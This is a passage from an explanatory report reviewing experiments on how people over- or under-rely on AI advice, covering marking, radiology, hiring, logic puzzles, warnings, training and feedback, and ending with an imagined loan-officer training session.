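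The product did not exist, and after ten perfect suggestions in a row, reviewers may have trusted it more than they would trust a real tool. But a real tool that is usually right would also give reviewers long runs of good advice before giving bad advice.

In the mammogram study, the readers might have followed a senior colleague's wrong rating just as readily. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested this with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw one student's five answers to an exercise, a list of which answers were correct, and a mark of 5 out of 10. Half the teachers read that a colleague had given the mark, and half that an AI grading system had. The mark was always wrong. It was too harsh when the student had four correct answers and deserved 8, and too lenient when the student had one correct answer and deserved 2.

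The researchers measured how far each teacher's final mark was from the fair mark. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would be three points off.

| Mark shown | Average error, colleague's label | Average error, AI label | Adjusted effect of the AI label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 1.38 points | 1.58 points | +0.30 (95% interval 0.10 to 0.50) |
| Too lenient | 1.93 points | 1.81 points | −0.11 (95% interval −0.63 to 0.41) |

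The headline result, a 22 per cent larger error under the AI label, applies only to harsh marks. It is adjusted for differences between teachers, such as age and subject, and the raw averages differ by about 14 per cent. The interval for lenient marks is wide enough to include an effect as large as the one for harsh marks, although an analysis combining the two scenarios found a significant difference between them.

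The wrong mark influenced teachers more than the label saying whether an AI or a colleague had given it. Even when they thought a colleague had made the mistake, teachers on average corrected only about half of a three-point error that they could have found by counting ticks. When the mark was labelled as the AI's, they corrected somewhat less of the error for students who deserved a higher mark. If claims staff behaved the same way, they would let more wrongful refusals stand when software had proposed them than when a colleague had. This is speculative, since a teacher marking one exercise for a survey has less reason to be careful than an official handling a real claim.

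Every mark in the experiment was wrong, so it could not measure how often teachers override correct ones. The effect was clearest among teachers under 51, those with postgraduate degrees and those who felt confident with technology, but the intervals for some of these groups overlap. At the least, the result gives employers no reason to assume that their most technically confident staff will check AI output best.

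### Professionals who ignore good advice

Other professionals have made the opposite mistake. In the summer of 2023, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues from the European Commission and the Polytechnic University of Valencia studied 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany (*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). Each participant chose between two applicants 12 times. The applicants were real people who had earlier done sums against the clock or decided how much of a loan to repay. Participants earned more if the person they chose had done more sums or repaid more.

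Some participants made their decisions alone, while others saw grades from one of two AI systems. The "fair" system ignored gender and nationality, while the "generic" one used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which system they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

Participants followed the two systems equally, which suggests that the warning did not make them more sceptical. But they did not follow either very much, and the Commission's EU Policy Lab (2024) wrote that overseers "largely ignored AI advice". When the AI graded one applicant two steps above the other, participants chose the higher-graded one only about 55 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Most of them would have earned significantly more by always following the AI.

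Even this slight influence changed which gender participants favoured. Without AI, they favoured women on average. With the fair system that preference disappeared, and with the generic system they favoured men. The fair system did not remove their preference by nationality. An influence too weak to decide many individual cases can still change which group gets more of the jobs if it is always in the same direction.

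The experiment does not show how often participants caught wrong advice, because the paper reports how their choices varied with the AI's grades, not whether each recommendation was right. In the researchers' tests on the applicants' data, the generic systems misclassified about 9 per cent of applicants and the fair ones about 16 per cent, though the researchers warn that such tests can make a model look more accurate than it is. Participants had no way to learn how well the AI was doing. In follow-up interviews, some said they needed that feedback and clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

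Doctors have also given AI too little weight. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), 227 professional radiologists looked for disease in chest X-rays, with or without an AI's estimate of how likely each condition was, and with or without the patient's clinical history. The researchers scored the radiologists against the combined opinion of five chest radiology specialists who had assessed the same X-rays.

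The AI was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists, yet seeing its estimates did not make the radiologists more accurate on average. They shifted their assessments towards the AI's estimates, but by too little. The estimates improved the radiologists' accuracy when the AI's confidence was high and reduced it when the AI's predictions were uncertain. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI was not given, improved the radiologists' diagnoses.

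Participants reported probabilities instead of accepting or rejecting a recommendation, so these results cannot be converted directly into detection and false override rates. The specialists' opinion is only a stand-in for the truth, because most of these conditions have no definitive test.

### How overreliance and underreliance coexist

The same person can show both overreliance, which is accepting AI advice when it is wrong, and underreliance, which is rejecting it when it is right. The car buyers accepted about 61 per cent of the wrong advice and rejected 28 per cent of the right advice. The mammogram results look like overreliance mainly because the striking figure comes from the wrong suggestions. When the suggestion was right, inexperienced readers still gave a wrong rating about one time in five.

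In the chest X-ray experiment, Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists gave the AI's estimates too little weight and treated them as independent of their own readings, even though both came from the same X-ray.

Suppose a radiologist begins with no view either way, sees a faint shadow and judges a 70 per cent chance of disease. The AI also gives 70 per cent, based only on the same shadow. She has learned nothing new and should stay at 70 per cent. If she treats the AI's output as independent evidence, she multiplies the odds of 7 to 3 by themselves and arrives at 84 per cent. If she gives it only half the weight that independent evidence would deserve, she still reaches 78 per cent, so she can underweight the AI and still raise her estimate too far.

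If the AI had instead seen something she had missed, and was almost certain that the patient was healthy, giving it half its weight would leave her too worried. So the same habit makes her change her mind too much in one case and too little in another. The researchers show that a person who only underweights the AI always gains from seeing it. The harm comes from counting shared evidence twice. Double counting may also be why the car buyers were reassured when two verdicts from one model agreed.

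The fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues showed that a reviewer can think highly of her own judgement without putting in the effort to justify it.

Telling reviewers in general to be more sceptical of the tool, or to trust it more, would correct one of these errors and worsen the other. Reviewers need to know what information the AI based its advice on and whether they have any that it lacked.

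### Pay and responsibility

Paying people for accuracy did not guarantee good review in two experiments. Better incentives might still help, and a common suggestion is that people review badly in experiments because nothing depends on it. The professionals in the Commission's study earned less than they could have because they ignored the AI. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) paid 27 people according to how many visual puzzles they solved, and told them that the AI had historically been right about 76 per cent of the time. Seeing its answers raised their score only from 37 to 50 per cent. Neither experiment compared different levels of pay, so neither shows what a larger reward would do.

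Financial rewards for correct decisions can only make people try harder, and someone who misjudges her own accuracy may override more good advice when she tries harder. These rewards also work only if someone finds out which decisions were correct. In a benefits office or a bank, that would require something like blind re-review.

After marking, the teachers in the experiment rated how able and how responsible they thought the source of the suggested mark was. Goulas and colleagues attribute about 73 per cent of the AI label's effect on harsh marks to perceived ability and about 47 per cent to perceived responsibility. These shares overlap, so they add up to more than 100 per cent. If this is right, people may correct a tool less when they feel it is responsible for its own output, and an organisation should avoid presenting it as a colleague with duties of its own.

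However, the evidence that teachers deferred more is much stronger than the evidence for this explanation. They gave these ratings after choosing a mark, so they may have been justifying their choice. The paper also reports that teachers considered the AI less able than a human colleague in both scenarios, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that they deferred to it because it seemed more able.

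### Making people think before they accept

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews research on how people respond to false statements by AI. It separates three steps: doubting an answer, checking it, and letting the result affect the decision. A referee, for example, might never doubt a citation, might doubt it but not look it up, or might look it up and miss the problem. Most of the studies reviewed measured only whether people followed the wrong answer, so it is often unclear which step failed.

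Researchers have suggested that regular users of generative AI may stop monitoring their own thinking and leave the monitoring to the system, a state called "cognitive surrender". Blanchard and colleagues think this idea still needs evidence in settings where an organisation supplies the AI.

Cognitive forcing designs make people engage with a case before they can accept the AI's answer. The screen might delay the answer or hide it until the person has given their own. In 2021, Buçinca and colleagues tested this on decisions about nutrition. According to Mishra and colleagues, such designs reduce overreliance but require more effort.

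In a later experiment, *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) tested three controls and examined right and wrong advice separately. They recruited 400 people online in the United States. Each participant answered two difficult logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test, and estimated the number of beans or sweets in two jars. Participants answered alone first, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. About half the advice on the logic questions was wrong. One group saw plain advice. The other groups saw a disclaimer, highlighting on the words the model was least certain about, or an argument that implied the answer without stating it.

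The table covers logic questions on which a person's first answer differed from the advice. Its last column uses the break-even condition to compare each control with plain advice. If a control raises the detection rate by x and the false override rate by y, it reduces errors only when the AI's error rate is above y/(x + y).

| Advice on the logic questions | Detection rate | False override rate | AI error rate above which the control helps |
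|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 44% | 34% | – |
| With a disclaimer | 56% | 29% | Any |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 62% | 48% | 44% |
| With the answer implied | 63% | 42% | 30% |

In the first row, people who had already recorded their own answer still switched to wrong advice 56 per cent of the time, so judging first did not make them immune to bad advice. Some of these switches did no damage because they replaced one wrong answer with another. The questions were so hard that only 36 per cent of first answers were right. Every group answered before seeing the advice, so the experiment cannot show whether judge-first order is better than seeing the advice immediately.

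Committing to a judgement could also make people too stubborn. In the visual puzzles, Cohen and colleagues found that each extra point of initial confidence, on a five-point scale, cut the odds of adopting a conflicting AI answer by about 42 per cent. This helps a confident reviewer resist wrong advice, but it also makes her less likely to accept good advice when she is mistaken.

Hiding the final answer also helped people catch bad advice but led them to reject more good advice. In the jar task, Bo and colleagues left out the last step of the AI's calculation, so people had to work out its estimate themselves. If any movement towards the AI's number counts as acceptance, detection of bad advice rose from 15 to 43 per cent, but false overrides rose from 9 to 33 per cent. Relative to their first attempt, people also spent almost twice as long on the advice as those who saw plain advice. Some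 probably thought that working out the estimate wasn't worth the effort.

### Disclaimers and highlighted words

The disclaimer reminded people to verify the information because the AI might not know their full context. Of the three controls, only this one appeared to raise detection without also raising false overrides, and it took hardly any extra time.

This result is weaker than it looks. Bo and colleagues compared each control with plain advice on the logic questions, and again on the jars under three definitions of acceptance. In these 12 comparisons of how well people told good advice from bad, the only significant improvement came from the disclaimer on the logic questions. Chance alone produces a result of that size about once in 20 comparisons.

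Other studies also give little reason to rely on general warnings. Blanchard and colleagues report that a standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. In another study, warnings made people more sceptical of AI in general without reducing the influence of the specific falsehoods they read. A disclaimer that appears on every draft also doesn't show which drafts are wrong. Participants in the experiment saw it only four times, and staff who see it 40 times a day may stop reading it.

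Highlighting gave people more specific information, but it did not clearly help them. On the logic questions, it raised detection and false overrides by similar amounts. People who saw highlighting also rated the advice as less accurate and less helpful than people who saw plain advice did, even though the advice was equally good. The highlighting marked words to which the model had given a low probability. A correct point can contain such words because there are several ways to phrase it, and a false claim can contain none.

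Across all the groups, people's confidence in their answers to the logic questions rose more when they had wrongly accepted or rejected advice than when they had made the right choice. Asking reviewers how confident they were would therefore not have revealed the errors either.

### Explanations that people can check

Written explanations produced the strongest improvement in both rates in a second experiment on the LSAT. Cohen and colleagues gave 80 people ten questions each, with advice from ChatGPT-5 that was wrong 40 per cent of the time. Twenty people saw only the model's answer, and three other groups of 20 also saw additional information.

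| Added to the AI's answer | Wrong advice corrected | Right advice rejected | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 27.5% | 37.5% | 48.5% |
| The AI's explanation | 47.5% | 10.8% | 72.5% |
| An expert's explanation | 36.2% | 31.7% | 55.5% |
| The AI's probability for each option | 35.0% | 45.0% | 47.0% |

The first measure is stricter than a detection rate, because people had to reject the wrong answer and find the right one. People who saw the AI's explanations did better on both measures and were the only group to beat the AI's score of 60 per cent. They still left more than half of the AI's errors uncorrected.

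The same team found no comparable result with visual puzzles, in which people choose the missing piece of a pattern. A hundred people took part, again in groups of 20, and the AI was again wrong 40 per cent of the time. Those who saw its explanations corrected 16.2 per cent of its errors, compared with 37.5 per cent for those who saw its probabilities, but chance could account for the difference. In the earlier experiment with 27 people, explanations made participants more confident but not more accurate.

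One plausible reason for the contrast is that readers can check a verbal argument against the passage. If the AI claims that option C contradicts the second sentence, they can read that sentence. A description of a visual pattern is harder to check. Explanations in the used-car experiment likewise described how the model had reached its verdict but gave people no new evidence about the car. They increased acceptance of right advice by about five percentage points but did not measurably improve detection of wrong advice.

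The review by Blanchard and colleagues similarly reports that links to sources reduced reliance on wrong answers by making checking easier, while explanations alone could make people rely more on both right and wrong answers. This supports the imaginary bank's rule that each statement in a draft should link to the page it came from.

The groups had only twenty people each, so the explanation result needs repeating before an organisation relies on it. None of these participants was a professional reviewer.

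### Signals about the case in hand

A more direct approach is to tell reviewers how likely each piece of advice is to be right. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a preprint, reports a randomised trial of this approach with 72 physicians who had received AI training. Each worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted serious errors in three of the six recommendations.

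Half the physicians saw only the recommendations. The others also saw how accurate ChatGPT was on a standard test, along with an accuracy score and a red, amber or green light for each case. Each case's score was the average of ratings from three AI models built by different developers. Reviewers who did not know which group each physician was in then graded the physicians' diagnostic reasoning.

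Physicians who saw the signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.4 to 13.9, so the gain could be almost negligible or quite large. The result is encouraging because the participants were professionals doing a task that resembled part of their work.

The overall score does not show whether the gain came from catching more of the planted errors, wasting less time doubting good recommendations, or both. The physicians also received two kinds of information at once, so the trial cannot separate the effect of the case-by-case signal from that of the general accuracy figure. And the signal works only if at least one of the other models detects the error. If they all make the same mistake, the light will be green for a wrong recommendation.

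The used-car screen, by contrast, showed people that the AI's verdicts conflicted but not what the conflict meant, and their detection rate stayed at about 46 per cent in those cases. A traffic light comes with an instruction that everybody understands. That difference may explain the results, although the conflict did not predict errors in the used-car experiment, so people had nothing to gain by heeding it.

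In the other experiments, showing people probabilities alone did not improve scores on the logic questions or radiologists' average performance. A reliable signal may do more good if the organisation uses it to divide the work between AI and people. Cohen and colleagues calculated that the score on the visual puzzles would have risen from 60.5 to 69.5 per cent if the AI's answer had been used whenever its leading option was far enough ahead, and people's own answers otherwise. This estimate is promising but untested, because they calculated it after the experiment from one group's answers.

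### When lower acceptance is worth having

Only three controls have shown signs of helping people tell right advice from wrong: explanations they can check, accuracy signals for each case and, less convincingly, a disclaimer. Highlighting mostly lowered acceptance of all advice. Implying the answer had the same effect in the jar task, and its apparent advantage on the logic questions was too small to distinguish from chance. Separate verdicts raised acceptance of all advice.

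A control that only makes people more reluctant to accept advice can still be worthwhile if the AI is wrong often enough. Suppose the rates from the logic questions held for a tool that was wrong 10 per cent of the time. In 1,000 cases, highlighting would lead reviewers to reject 18 more wrong recommendations and 126 more right ones. Implying the answer would lead them to reject 19 more wrong ones and 72 more right ones. Either control would do more harm than good unless accepting a wrong recommendation was several times as bad as rejecting a right one. The balance would be worse with more than two options, because a person who rejects wrong advice may then choose another wrong answer.

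With an accurate tool, screens that make advice more persuasive can instead reduce the total number of mistakes. In the used-car experiment, showing both separate verdicts and explanations lowered the detection rate and the false override rate by about nine points each. If a tool were wrong 10 per cent of the time, reviewers would wrongly override about 81 fewer recommendations in every 1,000 and miss about nine more errors. An organisation that cared only about total mistakes would choose this design, but the screen would weaken a human review meant specifically to catch wrongful refusals.

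The experiments used far more wrong advice than most organisations would tolerate. In those that compared screens, the advice was wrong in between a quarter and a half of cases. Reviewers who see an error only once in 50 cases may be less alert, so they could catch a smaller share of errors than these experiments found. Even so, no screen in the used-car experiment or on the logic questions raised detection to 70 per cent, the minimum that the imaginary bank set for its loan officers.

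## Experiments on training people to check AI output

If a better screen does not get the bank's loan officers to catch 70 per cent of wrong recommendations, the bank can try training them. It could explain how the AI works and where it tends to fail, warn them that it makes mistakes, or let them work with it while it makes some. It could also drill them in a checking routine and tell them after each case what they missed. Most courses combine several of these methods, so a study of a whole course rarely shows which one helped. Researchers have also tested the methods more or less separately, mostly on students.

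As with a screen, the test is whether officers catch more wrong recommendations without rejecting many more right ones.

### Working with a system that fails

In some of the earliest experiments, Dietrich Manzey's group at the Berlin Institute of Technology asked engineering students to look after the life support system of a simulated spacecraft. When a valve leaked or a sensor broke, an automated aid raised an alarm, identified the fault and recommended a repair. Students could check the diagnosis by clicking on tank levels, flow rates and graphs, but each reading disappeared after ten seconds. They also had to do two smaller tasks at the same time.

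In a 2006 experiment, the group let some students see the aid give wrong diagnoses during training and only told others that it could fail. Those who had seen wrong diagnoses checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but they did not check the spacecraft more often when the aid reported nothing. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey also reported in 2008 that people who had experienced failures in training relied on the aid more critically.

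A companion study that year, *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, used missed alarms in training instead. The researchers told all 24 students that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. During training, the aid detected all ten faults for one group. For the other group it missed two of the ten, and the experimenter gave students feedback on how many faults they had detected.

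In the test, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then missed one. Of the students who had only heard about failures, 80 per cent missed it too, compared with 18 per cent of those who had experienced missed alarms. When the aid later missed another fault, 22 per cent of the first group and 18 per cent of the second also missed it. By then the first group had experienced a failure too, so it had learned the same lesson, but only after most of its members had missed a fault.

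These missed faults were errors of omission. The last fault tested errors of commission, because the aid gave a wrong diagnosis. The training made no difference to these errors. Overall, 74 per cent of students ordered the wrong repair, split almost evenly between the two groups. Students had learned to distrust the alarm but not the diagnosis. Similarly, a loan officer who has seen the AI overlook a letter may still trust its arithmetic. Bahner and colleagues concluded that training should include failures of each main function.

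### Can training prevent automation bias?

In their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training cannot prevent automation bias and that simple practice cannot overcome complacency. Complacency means monitoring an automated system too little, usually while busy with other tasks.

An experiment published the same year had a more hopeful result. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey gave 88 students the spacecraft task and told them to cross-check every diagnosis. For half the students, the aid's first diagnosis of the working session was wrong. After five or 20 correct diagnoses, the aid gave every student a wrong one. Only 2 of the 44 students who had already seen a wrong diagnosis accepted the later one, compared with 9 of the other 44.

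Seeing the aid fail once reduced students' errors of commission when the later failure was of the same kind. The effect lasted through the longer, two-hour sessions. Students who had seen an early failure opened 97 per cent of the readings they needed to check later diagnoses, compared with 92 per cent for the others, even though their trust in the aid partly recovered. However, the result depends on only 11 students who made the error, and the failure occurred during the work itself, not in a course weeks before. Neither this experiment nor the one on missed alarms measured how often students rejected correct diagnoses.

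No experiment here eliminated these errors, so the review is right if "prevent" means eliminate. But what people experience beforehand can make a difference, and the review is too pessimistic if it is read as denying that.

Telling people to look at the evidence may not be enough. Of the 11 students, six had not opened all the relevant readings. The other five had, but Reichenbach and colleagues suspected that most of them had not properly taken in what they saw. A loan officer could similarly see the date on a contract and fail to notice that it contradicts the AI's summary.

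### Explaining how AI works

A short explanation of how AI works can make people more sceptical of its answers without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, tested this on 36 final-year school pupils in Estonia. One group read about how ChatGPT predicts the next piece of text, its limitations and how to use it wisely, with screenshots of its mistakes. The other read only a general introduction. Each pupil then worked on eight maths puzzles, each with a solution from ChatGPT. Half of the solutions were wrong.

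Pupils who had read the longer text accepted 48.7 per cent of the wrong solutions, compared with 55.9 per cent in the other group. They also rejected 36.8 per cent of the right ones, compared with 19.1 per cent. Only the second difference was statistically significant. If both differences were real, the break-even condition implies that the text would reduce mistakes only for a tool that was wrong more than 71 per cent of the time.

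That estimate favours the text because it assumes everyone who rejects a wrong answer then finds the right one. In the experiment, pupils who rejected a wrong solution solved the puzzle themselves in only 22 of 69 cases.

The experiment had too few pupils to rule out a useful effect on how often they accepted wrong advice. The reported averages and spreads are compatible with anything from a 27-point fall in acceptance to a 13-point rise. The researchers also excluded five pupils who had spent less than 30 seconds on the longer text, so the remaining readers of that text were probably more diligent than a typical class.

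Other short texts have worked better. Puppart and Aru cite a 2021 study by Chiang and Yin, who reduced overreliance by telling people that an AI system performed worse on unfamiliar data. In 2023 Morrill and Noetel reduced both overreliance and underreliance with a five-minute text. Puppart and Aru suggest that people may trust ChatGPT differently from the simulated systems in earlier experiments. Chiang and Yin's text also told people when to expect mistakes, which may be more useful to a reviewer than knowing how the system generates words.

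In a 2025 trial by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues, all 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour AI literacy programme. According to the trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, the programme covered what large language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output. *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, a summary in NEJM Clinician, reports that each physician diagnosed six fictitious patients and could consult ChatGPT, which about 70 per cent did. One group received suggestions without errors, while the researchers planted serious errors in some of the other group's suggestions.

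Physicians who received the flawed suggestions scored about 14 percentage points lower on diagnostic reasoning, so 20 hours of training did not fully protect them from wrong advice. Because every physician had taken the course, the result doesn't show how much the training helped. Measuring that would require an untrained group facing the same cases. If the same errors lowered that group's scores by 25 points, the course prevented almost half the drop, but if they lowered them by 14 points, it prevented none of it.

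*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, a trial with 60 AI-trained doctors, has the same problem, and so does the trial of accuracy signals, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. These trials can compare ways of supplying AI to trained doctors, but they cannot show whether the doctors needed the training.

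### Warning people about mistakes

A warning is easier to give than a course, but its effect is unreliable. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, ran three experiments with a simple imaginary medical task. Participants judged whether a patient had a disease by deciding whether dark or light cells were more common in a tissue sample. They judged 60 samples with an AI's recommendation and then 25 without it. The AI was wrong on ten of the 60, always on the same type of sample, where one colour outnumbered the other by 60 to 40.

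The table shows how often participants made the AI's mistake on that type of sample, first with its advice and then without it. The figures for the second experiment are averages of two versions of the task.

| Experiment | What participants read about errors | Mistakes with the AI on | Mistakes with the AI off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: 175 students | Nothing | 29% | 19% |
| 1 | "80% of the recommendations" are correct | 20% | 13% |
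| 1 | "20% of the recommendations" are wrong | 13% | 7% |
| 2: 198 adults online | Nothing | 30% | 28% |
| 2 | AI can be biased and make mistakes | 17% | 14% |
| 3: 243 adults online | Nothing | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | AI can be biased and make mistakes | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | The same warning, but no AI at any point | 4% | 6% |

In the first experiment, students who read that 20 per cent of recommendations were wrong made fewer mistakes than those who read nothing about errors. The difference became statistically significant in the second half of the AI-assisted part, as the uninformed students followed the AI more. Vicente and Matute recommend emphasising the error rate over the accuracy rate, but the difference between students who read one and those who read the other could be due to chance.

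The general warning helped in the second experiment but made almost no difference in the third while the AI was on. The researchers still concluded that the warning protected people after the AI was turned off. They based this on a comparison with people who had never used the AI: the unwarned group's mistakes differed significantly from theirs, and the warned group's did not. But the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other either, so the third experiment is weak evidence for that protection.

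The task was easy for people who never had the AI. They made about 1.9 mistakes on average across all 60 samples, while people with the AI made about 3.8 if warned and 3.9 if not. An organisation that found the same pattern in its own work would do better to switch the AI off than to improve the warning.

Most people given the AI also knew that it made mistakes. In the third experiment, 81 per cent of the unwarned group said they had noticed errors, and these participants estimated the error rate at about 19 per cent on average, close to the true 17 per cent. The warning mostly told people something they would soon discover themselves. Their difficulty was rejecting a particular recommendation while it was on the screen.

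In all three experiments, participants rejected correct advice less than 2 per cent of the time on average, whether or not they were warned. In the Estonian study, the explanatory text coincided with nearly twice as many rejections of correct advice. The difficulty of the task may explain the difference. Someone who can see which colour is more common can reject only the advice that looks wrong, but a pupil who cannot solve the puzzle has no way to tell which solution to doubt. If so, warnings are most useful to staff who already know how to check the answer.

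### Practising on AI answers

Practice can teach people to question an AI's answer, at least for a couple of days. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-hour workshop at a French school for pupils mostly aged 13 to 15. After an introduction to how chatbots work and fail, small groups received a goal and a draft prompt. They predicted whether the prompt would get a satisfactory answer, tried it, evaluated the result and, if necessary, revised the prompt or continued the conversation.

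Two days later, 76 of these pupils and 40 who had not attended solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt. The researchers had left important information out of three prompts without telling the pupils, so these prompts were likely to produce vague or incomplete answers.

When pupils used one of these poor prompts, those who had attended the workshop asked a follow-up question 59.2 per cent of the time, compared with 27.9 per cent for the others. Workshop pupils accepted 51.5 per cent of the poor prompts, compared with 66.7 per cent for the others. They also accepted slightly fewer of the good prompts (74.4 against 79.2 per cent), but that difference could be due to chance. They judged the chatbot's answers more accurately, and their own final answers were modestly better.

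The workshop had a larger effect on poor prompts than on good ones. This looks like the selective scepticism a bank would want, but the study cannot establish it, because the difference could be due to chance. The researchers also assigned whole classes by timetable instead of assigning pupils at random, so the classes may have differed already. Another 27 pupils took the workshop but missed the test. The comparison group did no alternative activity, so part of the benefit may have come just from spending two hours thinking about chatbots.

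The workshop did not teach pupils to check facts against outside sources either. A follow-up question can improve the answer to a vague request, but it is a poor way to check a specific claim. If the bank's AI has misread a contract, the loan officer has to read it himself to find the error, because asking the AI whether it is sure gives him no independent evidence.

### What feedback teaches

People who never find out whether the AI was right may not learn how much to rely on it. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, asked psychology students to answer 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability. The students then discussed five of their answers with an adviser. In the main conditions, the adviser was GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model instructed to argue for a particular answer. All the students read that the adviser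 might be wrong and that they should think critically.

In the third experiment, the model was right in all of the first four conversations for some students and wrong in all four for others. Some students learned the right answer after each conversation, and others did not. In the fifth conversation, the model always argued against a correct answer that the student had been very sure of. The table shows how many students it talked out of that answer.

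| The model's first four answers | Students who got feedback | Students who got none |
|---|---|---|
| All right | 67% | 38% |
| All wrong | 21% | 48% |

Without feedback, students were no less likely to believe a model that had been wrong every time. They appeared more likely to believe it, but that difference could be due to chance. With feedback, they became much more resistant to it.

But students who had learned from feedback that the model was right four times accepted its first mistake, in the fifth conversation, more often than students who had received no feedback. They had learned how far to trust the model in general, but not how to check a particular claim. If the bank's AI is right nine times in ten and officers learn only whether each recommendation was right, they may mainly learn to accept the next one. Feedback should therefore show officers which evidence they missed, and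 the practice cases must include enough AI mistakes.

Knowledge of the subject also matters. In the first experiment, students had little confidence in their own answer to the question in the last conversation. Even with feedback, 61 per cent of those whose model had been wrong four times adopted its fifth answer.

The third experiment also suggests that officers should look at the evidence before they discuss it with the AI. A model that could argue for an answer in conversation persuaded 42 per cent of students in the final round, compared with 17 per cent for a one-line message stating an answer.

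### AI literacy and overconfidence

After a course, staff may feel more competent than they are. The Estonian pupils who read the longer text rated themselves better informed about how ChatGPT works and how to use it wisely, but not significantly better informed about its limitations. They were also not significantly better at rejecting its mistakes. In the French study, pupils' answers to questionnaires about their views of AI and awareness of their own thinking did not reliably predict how they used the chatbot or how well they did. The bank therefore cannot judge a course by asking officers whether they feel more confident.

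Evidence is mixed on whether people who already know about AI defer to it less. Puppart and Aru report that a 2021 study by Jacobs and colleagues found clinicians who were "not at all familiar" with machine learning were seven times as likely to choose a treatment in line with the AI's recommendation as those who were "extremely familiar". In the Greek marking experiment by Goulas and colleagues, however, deference to the AI label was clearest among teachers who felt confident with technology. Neither result shows what effect a training course would have, because people who already know about AI may differ from their colleagues in other ways.

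Another approach is to train people to judge their own certainty. In *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026), 300 novices estimated the probability that images of white blood cells showed cancer. They first judged 100 images and learned the answer after each. They were correct about 70 per cent of the time, yet almost half their estimates were either at most 10 per cent or at least 90 per cent. They then practised with predictions from an AI that was 94 per cent accurate, before judging new images alone.

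The first group saw the AI's original probabilities, which were more cautious than its accuracy justified. The second saw probabilities adjusted to match its accuracy, which were often close to 0 or 100 per cent. The third saw only "cancer" or "not cancer". Only the first group became better calibrated, meaning that their stated certainty came closer to how often they were right. Their calibration error, where zero is perfect, fell from 0.063 to 0.041.

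All three groups became slightly more accurate, with no clear difference between them. People who practised with the cautious display seem to have learned mainly to express less certainty, not to recognise cancer better. That could still help reviewers who override good advice because they are too sure of themselves, as people did in the fact-checking experiment. But the researchers tested people without AI straight after the practice, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would use AI advice better. A display that understates the AI's accuracy should be used only in training, because in live work it would encourage officers to reject good recommendations.

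### What courses teach

Courses cover much more than checking AI output. The U.S. Department of Labor's *AI Literacy Framework* sets out five areas: understanding how AI works, exploring its uses, directing it with clear prompts, evaluating its output and using it responsibly. Evaluating output involves assessing results for accuracy and relevance and improving on them. Responsible use includes protecting critical information and "ensuring accountability for outcomes".

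The framework dates from February 2026 and is voluntary, according to Ogletree Deakins, an American law firm. It also contains seven principles for delivering training. The U.S. Department of Labor says it is meant to help the public workforce system find suitable courses. It is therefore a guide to designing and choosing courses and should not be read as evidence that they work.

This breadth makes sense for a worker who may use AI to write, search or analyse data, but a reviewer has a narrower job. The loan officer needs to know that his bank's AI sometimes counts the same account twice, and which document would show the error. He can learn this from the bank's own records of past mistakes, but not from any national framework.

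Some courses add practice on a realistic task. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year medical students attended a lecture on what AI can and cannot do, then used a web application with a built-in chatbot for a diagnostic exercise. Unlike a lecture alone, such an exercise lets teachers see what students do with a chatbot's advice.

### A training session for loan officers

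The imaginary bank could build a three-hour session from these findings. Each officer works through 12 fictional applications, spending 12 minutes on each decision and 3 on feedback. Four of the AI's 12 drafts are wrong, each with a different error: a misread date, an overlooked letter, an account counted twice and an old lending rule. The errors differ because the Berlin students who learned about one kind of failure did not become more alert to another. The trainer explains that real drafts contain fewer mistakes.

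In one case, a courier firm asks for $40,000 to buy a second van.

1. **Predict.** The officer reads the application before he sees the AI's draft. He writes "approve, 70 per cent sure" and notes one thing the draft might get wrong, which is whether the firm's main contract is secure.
2. **Inspect.** He opens the draft. It recommends approval and makes three main claims: the firm is six years old, the van costs $40,000, and a supermarket contract worth $9,000 a month runs until the end of next year.
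3. **Check.** He asks which claim would change his decision if it were false. The firm's exact age would not, but the contract would. He opens the signed contract and the firm's bank statements instead of the AI's summary. The contract ended in June, and so did the payments.
4. **Record.** Next to the AI's claim, he writes what he found: "Contract ended in June. No payments since." He then enters his final decision and how sure he is of it.
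5. **Get feedback.** The trainer shows him the mistake and the page that reveals it. If he had rejected the draft because he disliked the courier business, he would learn that he had reached the right decision for the wrong reason.
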